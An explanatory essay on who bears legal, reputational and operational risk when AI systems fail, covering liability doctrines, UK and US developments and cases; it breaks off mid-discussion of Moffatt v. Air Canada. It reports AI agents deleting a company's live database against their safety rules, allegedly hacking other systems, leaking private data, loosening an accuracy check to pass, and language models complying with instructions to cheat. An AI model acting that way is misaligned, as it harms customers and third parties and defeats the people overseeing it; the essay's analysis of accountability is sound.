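# Who is accountable when an AI system fails: allocating legal, reputational and operational risk

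## The parties, the three kinds of risk and a working example

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen loan applications, read medical scans, answer customers and write software. When these systems make mistakes, people and businesses can lose money, working time or customers, or be refused a loan they should have received. Allocating AI risk means settling who bears these losses. Statutes and courts assign some of them, and contracts and insurance move some from one company to another. The rest stay with the person or business that the mistake harmed.

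When an AI system fails, there is usually more than one party that might have to pay for the damage. In *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co describes an imaginary retailer whose AI system forecasts far too little demand for a best-selling product before Christmas. The retailer loses millions in sales, and its shareholders allege that it gave the market inaccurate information. The retailer relied on the forecast, but a second company supplied the application and a third developed the model inside it.

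Mistakes are also harder to trace in modern AI than in older software, because developers train most AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their rules. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that even a system's designers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output.

### The parties

In the working example, a fictional lender buys a model to screen loan applications. The developer is the company that built the model or sells it under its own name; statutes also use the terms provider and manufacturer. The lender is the deployer because it puts the system to use in its own work. The reviewer is an employee who checks the model's recommendations and can approve or override them. The user is whoever operates the system, here perhaps the loan officer who enters the application, and one person may be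 both user and reviewer. The claimant is an applicant whom the lender wrongly turns down and who seeks compensation.

"The developer" is often several companies. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor adapts another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on. A specialist firm helps to prepare the medical data, and a software developer writes the program around the model. Between them, these companies know what data went into the system and what the tests covered, and they can retrain it or warn customers about its limits. They never meet the patients, and the firm that prepared the data may have shaped the system a great deal while being the furthest removed from them.

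The deployer, by contrast, has immediate control because it can stop using the system, but it may have had little say in the design. Commercial confidentiality can also keep it from seeing the training data, a problem the Law Commission raises for public authorities that have to check their systems for bias. The deployer does know its own customers and staffing, and it decides how many reviewers there are and how much time each of them gets.

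Lists of the parties can easily leave out the reviewer. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026) is a legal statement drafted by a team of English barristers, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law. Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on its expert group, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026). The summary lists the participants as data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. The reviewer is not on this list, and the deployer has to fit under "users".

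Yet the reviewer is often the last person who could stop a particular mistake. Reviewers see the individual case and the model's output, but they usually don't know what data the model was trained on and can change only one decision at a time. They can also be wrong to accept an output or to reject it. A doctor who follows an AI system's mistaken diagnosis may be at fault, and the Law Commission asks whether a doctor who rejects a correct one might be too, especially where evidence suggests the system outperforms people at that task.

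Claimants often know little more than that they were harmed. To win, they may have to show why the system produced its output, which will probably require expensive expert evidence, and the developer may protect the technical details as trade secrets. The Law Commission cites *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a criminal sentence based partly on a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The offender argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but the method behind the score was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because the score used public data and his own answers and was not the only factor in the sentence.

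### Why the AI system is not among them

A lawsuit needs a defendant that the law recognises as a person, though not necessarily a human being. Legal personality is a set of rights and duties, such as the power to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Companies have it, and the Law Commission notes that legal systems have also granted a form of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI systems do not have it, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. An AI system also owns nothing, so it could not pay an award.

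Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, took the same line in September 2026. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* (2026) that Ferguson also criticised companies for describing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in human terms, which he saw as a way to escape liability for outcomes they had caused themselves.

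Idaho, North Dakota and Utah wrote the point into statute between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee. An Ohio bill, still pending in June 2026, would go further and specify who is liable. Under the version its sponsor introduced, an AI system could not own property or bear liability, users would be liable for the harm it causes, and developers would be liable in certain circumstances, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

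A legislature could instead make some AI systems legal persons. The Law Commission sets out the arguments for this without endorsing them: there would always be a defendant, developers might innovate more freely, and a system that could be liable might have an incentive to avoid causing harm. The objections are that developers could use their systems to avoid liability, and that a system would need its own funds to pay a judgment against it. The second objection is hard to overcome because someone would have to provide those funds. The obvious candidates are the developer and the deployer, so the legislature would still have to decide who should pay.

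### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday speech these words are nearly interchangeable. For working out who should bear a loss they need to stay apart.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate somebody or pay a penalty. Responsibility is the loosest of the three terms and concerns whose choice or care the outcome depended on, and whether that person deserves blame. Philosophers call a harm a "responsibility gap" when no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

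Responsibility can also be forward-looking. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who separated legal responsibility (repairing damage) and moral responsibility (facing punishment) from the sense of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect other people. In a study the article describes, drivers of self-driving cars said overall that they accepted responsibility, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take back control. An organisation can assign someone responsibility in a job description without giving them a sense of responsibility.

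Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender approves a wrong rejection after only a glance. The reviewer may bear some responsibility, depending on how much time and information the lender allowed. The lender is accountable, which means it owes the applicant an explanation and a fresh decision. Whether anyone is liable depends on the law that applies, and it may be that no one is.

Accountability can also influence a decision directly, which an organisation's liability for its AI agent does not. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist with an AI agent, either of which could make a failing physics simulation finish by loosening an accuracy check. The scientist knows that the shortcut may later damage their career. The agent has no career, and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences if it takes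 the shortcut. DeBardeleben accepts that liability makes those institutions more careful, but liability affects the agent's action only through precautions they took beforehand, such as limiting its permissions or requiring a person's approval. DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how strongly accountability or liability affects behaviour.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

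Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm.

Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. A person claiming for a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. The producer's having taken precautions is not in itself a defence.

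Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by another legal person, typically an employee, so an employer can owe compensation without having done anything wrong itself.

An example from the Law Commission shows how much the choice between negligence and strict liability can matter. A domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its makers had tested it heavily and designed it to avoid hurting people. In negligence, they would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable and a robot that shares a room with a child obviously might hurt the child. They could still avoid liability if they had taken every reasonable precaution, and the family would then recover nothing from them. Under strict liability, their precautions would not matter, and the dispute would be about whether the robot was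 defective.

Whittaker explains that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does, because the system is not a legal person. This limit matters more for AI than for most technologies. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using the system. So a lender that replaces a careless clerk with a model that makes the same mistakes has less exposure to vicarious liability than before. Other routes to liability remain, such as a non-delegable duty, whose holder stays liable even when someone or something else performs the task.

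Whittaker also notes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. For England, much of this is therefore informed opinion about how judges would apply old rules.

### Legal, reputational and operational risk

An AI failure can cost an organisation in court, in the market and in its own daily work.

Legal risk is the chance of having to compensate someone who was harmed or pay a penalty for breaking the law, usually to a public authority. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Reputational risk is the chance of losing trust, and with it customers. Operational risk covers stopped work, repairs and lost data.

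These losses can fall on different parties. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, was using an AI coding agent called Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes what happened, based largely on posts by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential failed to match. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups on the same volume. There was no reviewer, because no step required a person to confirm the deletion.

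The operational loss fell on PocketOS, which was disrupted for 30 hours, and on its customers. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that three months of reservations had vanished, and Hoodline (2026) reported that some rental locations rebuilt their bookings by hand. Those firms had bought booking software, and there is no sign that they had any say in whether PocketOS used a coding agent. Railway later recovered the data, within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane.

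The suppliers suffered much of the reputational damage. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, which includes the name of Anthropic's model but not PocketOS. Railway's chief executive put some of the blame back on the customer, telling Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had held an access token with full permissions. But he also acknowledged that the agent had used an old deletion command that lacked the usual delay, and Railway then fixed the command.

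The legal loss was still undetermined. Crane had retained a lawyer, and Hoodline suggested that a contract or negligence dispute might follow. In principle, PocketOS could have sued its suppliers or been sued by the rental firms.

The consequences of a much larger incident were divided in a similar way. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that the company that suffers the break-in pays for the clean-up.

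### The lender in numbers

The invented lender has bought its screening model from an outside developer. The model recommends which applications to reject, and reviewers on the lender's staff can overturn a recommendation before the applicant hears anything. All of these figures are invented:

- Each week the model recommends 1,200 rejections.
- Of those, 60 are wrong, meaning that the applicant met the lender's own standard for a loan.
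- The lender has four reviewers, and each has 30 hours a week for checking.
- A wrong rejection that stands costs the applicant $2,000, for instance in higher interest on a loan from somewhere else.

Nobody at the lender knows in advance which 60 recommendations are wrong. When the reviewers miss one, the applicant bears the $2,000 cost unless the law, a contract or the lender's own decision shifts it to somebody else.

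## Does handing a decision to an AI leave you answerable for its errors?

The case for moving that $2,000 from the applicant to the lender starts with the lender's decision to use the model at all:

1. The lender chose the system. It could have bought a different model, or none.
2. The lender set the system's powers. It decided which applications the model screens, whether a recommendation takes effect by itself and who may overturn it.
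3. The lender gains from the system, for instance through lower staff costs.
4. The lender could have kept the task and paid its own staff to read every application.
5. The model cannot answer for anything. It has no money, and nobody can sue it.
6. Whoever sets up an activity for their own benefit should not leave its predictable costs with outsiders who had no say in it.
7. The lender therefore accepts the model's errors along with its output, and has to answer for both.

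The conclusion depends heavily on the principle about outsiders. A hailstorm can't be held accountable for the damage it does, but nobody concludes from this that someone else must be. The lender's case is different because the lender used the model for its own advantage and could have chosen not to.

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He reserves moral agency for beings that act intentionally, understand norms and can account for what they do. AI systems don't meet this definition, and he concludes that the people who design them and delegate to them are responsible. That conclusion needs a further argument, because the definition shows only that the model isn't responsible. His historical comparisons suggest where that argument could come from. The Golem of Jewish folklore, for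 example, was an artificial protector that its human masters could override, so people had granted its power and could take it back.

A lender may even have chosen some of the errors. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* describes a bank whose credit model serves mainly to keep out risky borrowers, even though it also turns away some safe ones. If the invented lender set up its model this way, it chose to accept some of the 60 wrong rejections each week, knowing that safe applicants would be turned away but not which ones.

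These points support holding the lender accountable, even if nobody there behaved badly. The developer may also be accountable, because it too made choices, earned money from the model and could have held it back.

The argument also fails when its factual premises are false. A loan officer whose employer requires the model did not choose it or set its powers, and cannot do without it. The car rental firms that lost bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database were even further from the decision to use the agent. So the argument applies most clearly to organisations that had a real choice, and much less to the individuals who operate the systems those organisations bought.

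### Accountability and the power to change the decision

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, who writes about economics and finance, describes "accountability sinks", in which an organisation hands a decision to a rule book or a system and the people affected can't find anyone able to correct it. For example, an airline passenger asks to change a delayed flight. The employee at the desk would like to help, but the booking system blocks the change, and neither the manager nor the manager's manager can override it. Davies's principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

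That seems right about the employee at the desk. Blaming someone for an outcome they couldn't change is unfair, and it won't change the next outcome.

For the lender, though, the control principle and the delegation argument can make different people answerable. Each of the four reviewers handles about 300 recommended rejections a week, of which about 15 are wrong if the errors are spread evenly (these figures are invented, like all the lender's numbers). A reviewer can overturn any of them, but she can't change the model's threshold, buy a better model or hire a fifth reviewer. Her managers can, but they never see the individual applications. The reviewer who had a particular rejection on her screen is the obvious person who could have stopped it, but the lender decided that a model would screen loans under these conditions.

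An organisation can exploit this difference by telling the applicant that a person checked the decision, then disciplining that person, who becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It could also give up control on purpose. If the lender bought a model whose output no employee could change, its service would get worse, yet the control principle on its own would leave nobody at the lender accountable for a wrong rejection.

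Both problems become easier when we consider when each party had control. The lender had control early, when it chose the model, the staffing and the reviewers' powers. It could have kept the ability to correct errors, so it remains accountable for what followed from giving that up. The reviewer had control later and over much less, and how much she had depended on the lender. She should answer for approving an application without properly assessing it if she had the time and information to do so, but the lender should answer if she lacked either. In both cases the applicant should be able to go to the lender, because the applicant can't know whether the reviewer had enough time and information.

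### Errors that nobody could have predicted

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for some machines. On the traditional view, a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways its maker never programmed and its operator never requested. Matthias wrote that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine ..." (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). He concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He called the result a responsibility gap and thought society would have to live with it or stop using such machines.

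Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, which is a lawful request. To get the material, the agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted text. The user didn't ask for the copying, didn't know about it and couldn't supervise it, so the usual grounds for holding the user liable for copyright infringement are all weak. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Both defences depend on the agents having worked out the method themselves.

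Being unable to predict an error does not automatically remove responsibility for it. Nobody at the lender can predict which 60 of the loan model's recommendations will be wrong, but anyone who tests the model can predict that some will be. This is enough for the delegation argument, because the lender accepted a rate of error rather than a particular mistake. Similarly, a user may not foresee the copying in the market report, but a developer whose agents can collect material from the web should expect that some of them will collect material they shouldn't.

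Matthias's objection still holds for a kind of failure that careful testing would never have suggested, but even then it is mainly an objection to assigning blame. A lender that is not to blame can still give an applicant an explanation, a new decision and $2,000, much as a producer under strict liability pays for a defect it took every precaution against.

Philosophers have responded to the gap in different ways. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) treat it as preventable through good design. They set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system's behaviour should respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and any outcome should be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. For the lender, this would mean a model that responds to ability to repay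 and not to an accidental feature of the data, and a named manager who knows how often the model is wrong. A lender that meets neither condition has created the gap itself, which is a reason to hold it accountable. But the conditions don't settle who compensates the applicant, because a system can meet both and still make mistakes.

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, accepts that some responsibility gaps are real. In 2016 he warned of a "retribution gap": after a robot causes harm, people will want to punish someone, but there may be nobody who deserves it. By 2022 he was arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as might happen when a hospital has one bed for two patients. Handing such choices to a machine could spare people heavy guilt.

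Danaher counts it as a gain when AI relieves a decision-maker of the moral burden of a decision, but Susienka thinks the decision-maker can owe it to the person affected to carry that burden. She argues that when a decision goes to the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, that person deserves a human being who appreciates the stakes and bears the moral weight. Compensating people for errors would not answer her complaint, because she would object even if the AI system always decided correctly.

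The lender can deal with its 60 errors without resolving this disagreement. The applicants affected met its own standard for a loan, so approving them was the right answer and involved no tragic choice.

### Errors to which many people contributed

Another worry is that too many people could be held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists four barriers to accountability for harm from computers. One is the "problem of many hands", which arises when a large group builds something and there may be no one member who caused the harm in the way blame normally requires. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

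*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how several parties can contribute to an error even in a small task. An employee asks an AI agent to deal with a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send messages without asking for confirmation. The agent emails someone's private information to the wrong person. Each of the three parties did something fairly ordinary, and removing any one of their contributions would probably have prevented the disclosure.

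Companies can still be accountable when three of them each contribute to a data leak. There is reason to question all of them, just as there would be after a burglary if three people had each left one of three locks open. Dividing the blame is harder in practice, because a customer whose data has leaked can't tell which contribution mattered most, and each company has an incentive to blame the others.

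The delegation argument helps here by identifying the employer as the company the customer can turn to first. The employer picked the application, gave the agent access to the records and decided to use it on real customers. It is also the only one of the companies the customer has dealt with. It can answer to the customer first and pursue its supplier afterwards. But the argument does little to settle how much each company should finally pay, because its premises also apply to the application company and the developer of the underlying model. Each of them chose a component, gained from it and passed it on.

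### What people ask of a machine when cheating pays

People can also delegate to get a result they would rather not ask for openly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first of its four main studies, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

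| How the participant reported | What the participant chose | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each number | about 95% |
| By written rules | The number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By training data | One of three example datasets, ranging from honest reports to all sixes | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

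In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one setting short counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

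Their explanation is that a dial or a dataset lets people profit from cheating without explicitly telling the machine to cheat. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has plainly decided to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This is a good reason to be wary of excusing delegators because their instructions were general, since that would protect people most where, in these experiments, they cheated most. A lender that told a model only to maximise profit shouldn't be excused more readily than one that specified whom to reject.

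The later studies compared instructions given to machines with instructions given to people. In the third, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The fourth study replaced the die with an income tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended human agents to declare.

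Humans and language models differed far more in obedience. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about honesty worked less well, at least on three of the four models. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

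An employee may refuse an improper instruction, and an organisation that replaces the employee with a model may lose that safeguard without noticing. This is a reason to hold the organisation accountable for more, because it has removed someone who could have prevented the harm.

Delegating to humans can also lead to selfish outcomes, and delegating to machines does not always do so. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who would give away least. It found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how much people have to state about their intentions.

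### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has turned part of the delegation argument into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, some developers had tried to use this defence. The commentary links the law to IBM's 1979 point that computers cannot be accountable. If computers make decisions anyway, the people who built, modified or deployed them have to be accountable.

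The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant still has to prove a case under that rule or another. The statute also preserves other defences and lets a defendant bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

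If an applicant sues the invented lender for negligence in California, the lender can't defend itself by arguing that the model made the decision by itself. It can still argue that the applicant would have been refused anyway, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of error, or that the developer supplied a faulty model.

The foreseeability defence preserves much of Matthias's objection. California has barred defendants from arguing that the system acted autonomously, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and both arguments can describe the same event. How much the law changes will depend on whether judges require a defendant to have foreseen the particular output or only the general kind of error. Almost any error of a learning system would count as unforeseeable under the first test, but few would under the second.

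### The "rogue" agent and the man with the hammer

The nearest federal equivalent is a set of spoken remarks by Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he took a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that in "a lot of these circumstances" companies had announced that their agents broke loose, and the audit trails later showed that the agents had followed instructions. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer" ought to suffer the consequences.

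Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs these remarks. But they indicate how the agency may approach its cases. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The factual claim also does not hold in every case. PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them, so nobody had told it to do what it did. But Brinsa notes that the agent never exceeded its access. In an unrelated file, it found a token that let it delete live data. An organisation sets a system's powers through access as well as instructions, and here access determined how much damage the agent could do. The delegation argument therefore fits this case better than Ferguson's hammer analogy does.

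The hammer is also a poor guide to the developer's position, because it directs attention to the person who swung it and away from the manufacturer. In the OpenAI incident one company was both user and developer, but the two are usually separate, and Ferguson has been more lenient towards companies that only supply the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. As Brinsa summarises his view, a provider of a tool with lawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool illegally. The FTC set the order against Rytr aside in December 2025.

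Some laws also require a state of mind that no one involved may have had. Zweifel-Keegan reports the Senate testimony of Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, who agrees that AI agents don't act independently of their creators but thinks hacking laws fit agents badly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who *intentionally* gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks into a system while pursuing a harmless goal, there may be no person who intended the access. So there can be a responsibility gap under a criminal statute even where the company would have to pay compensation under ordinary negligence law.

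### Treating the system as the deployer's agent

A broader proposal is to apply the rules that already govern people who act for others. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose this in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), written after a Munich court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. They argue that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company answers for inaccurate summaries by writers it employs, and it is bound by contracts its human representatives sign. Schneier and Sanders argue that replacing these people with software should not change this.

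The essay's main reason is that if companies could blame faulty AI, they would have a motive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors even where the software was no better, because they would avoid liability as well as salaries. Air Canada sought a similar advantage when it described its chatbot as a "separate legal entity", and it lost. In England, the limit on vicarious liability may already give companies part of this advantage.

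The analogy with human agents raises the difficulty of deciding how far an AI agent's authority extends. Employers are generally liable only for acts connected closely enough with the employee's job. For an AI agent, the limit could be set by its instructions or by its access. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, it went outside its instructions but stayed within its access. If instructions set the limit, a deployer could write strict rules, hand over unrestricted credentials and deny liability whenever the agent broke the rules. Access is the safer test for outsiders, because an agent can harm them with the access it has, whatever its instructions were.

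Roman law faced a related question because enslaved people had no legal personality but could do business for their masters. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it. If the transaction came from managing a fund the master had entrusted to the enslaved person, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. The limit protected masters from ruin, but creditors bore whatever the fund didn't cover. A similar limit for AI agents would also leave outsiders with the uncovered losses, and an agent with a small budget and a powerful access token can do damage far beyond the value of anything its deployer set aside.

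## When the deployer must pay

A deployer can be accountable for an AI system's error without owing anyone compensation. To collect money, a claimant needs a rule of law that makes the deployer liable, and four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Did the deployer have a contract with the person harmed? If it promised a particular result, it may have to pay for breaking the promise however careful it was.
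2. Did it owe that person a duty of care, and did it fail to take reasonable care?
3. Did it owe a non-delegable duty? If so, it can't excuse itself by pointing to whoever, or whatever, did the work.
4. Did the harm come from a statement that counts as the deployer's own?

For England and Wales, the most detailed answers are in the legal statement that Lavy and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. It covers unintended harm, but not data protection, competition law, intellectual property or the use of AI by public authorities.

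The statement is persuasive but not binding. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the taskforce says it does not intend to give legal advice. Judges may well follow the statement anyway. The Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, as CMS notes in *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). English judges have also adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

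### Contracts and reasonable care

Contract comes first because a deployer may have promised more than reasonable care or limited what it owes. Whittaker reports that the drafters see no special difficulty in applying contract law to AI and expect contracts to allocate most of the liability between companies in the supply chain. But the people AI systems harm are often not parties to those contracts. A patient in a public hospital usually has no contract with the hospital, and a rejected job applicant usually has none with the employer.

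Without a contract, the usual claim is negligence. According to Whittaker, a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. Deployers are also likely to be liable for harm that a system causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The system's autonomy does not break the causal link between the deployer's carelessness and the harm, but the claimant still has to show that the deployer was careless. A model can't be careless, so the claimant has to look for carelessness in what people did, such as choosing the model, testing it, giving it access to data or deciding how to check its output.

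Professionals such as doctors, lawyers and architects must meet the standard of a competent member of their profession. They can fall below it by choosing an unsuitable model, skipping checks on the supplier or failing to validate the output. They can also fall below it by not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

Liability for failing to use AI will probably take time to appear. In medicine, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies, so a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour that an AI tool would have flagged. She has a good defence while many respectable radiologists still read scans without the tool, but a much weaker one once nearly all of them use it. Guidance from professional bodies may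 make this happen sooner. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026), expects such guidance to influence how courts judge professionals, and cites the rules already issued by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors as an example.

A professional firm can't make itself safe just by banning AI. It needs a reason that competent colleagues would accept for using or not using a tool on a given task.

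### Employees, hospitals and duties that stay put

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system, but not for the system itself. Mishcon de Reya points out that this applies only if the employee is liable for the harm.

Whether a company must pay for an injury can depend on whether a worker or the software made the decision that caused it, even when the injury and the company's business are the same. If a warehouse worker carelessly sends an AI-guided forklift down the wrong aisle and it hits a visitor, the employer is liable for the worker's carelessness, however well it trained him. If the software chooses the aisle by itself, there is no careless worker, so the visitor has to prove that the company was careless or bring a claim against the manufacturer.

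Non-delegable duties remove this difference for some claimants. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm the duty covers, even if the organisation was not negligent in allowing the system's use.

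Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, tests it properly and trains its staff, but a defect makes the tool miss a fracture. In ordinary negligence, the hospital could argue in its defence that it took reasonable care. A non-delegable duty removes that defence, and Whittaker adds that a National Health Service (NHS) trust could not escape liability by blaming the developer for the defect. This seems fair to the patient, who didn't choose the tool or deal with its supplier. The hospital chose the tool and may be able to recover the money under its contract with the supplier.

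Liability is less clear if the developer was careful too. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes non-delegable duties as a way of being held liable for a third party's negligence or wrongdoing. On that reading, a patient might still need to show that somebody was at fault, even if not the hospital. Mishcon de Reya's account does not include this condition. The difference matters for errors that no reasonable testing would have found, which are the errors that make AI hard to fit into negligence.

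### When a chatbot's words are the company's words

Many AI systems cause harm by giving people false information. English law has several rules on false statements, which impose different requirements on the deployer.

One is negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that people reasonably rely on. Whittaker reports that a company will generally be liable if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Another is defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In its draft, the taskforce asked whether the creator of an AI system was a "primary" publisher, who creates the words, or a "secondary" publisher, who only spreads them and has more protection. The final version drops this distinction and treats a company as a publisher if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is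 more likely to meet this test if someone there reviews the output before publication, or if the company deliberately uses the AI to make public statements in the course of business.

Although the first of these seems to discourage review, a company that publishes AI text commercially gains little by skipping it. The company is likely to count as a publisher anyway, and Whittaker notes that several common defences will be unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed.

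### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

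An Air Canada representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still contested the claim. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. It also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

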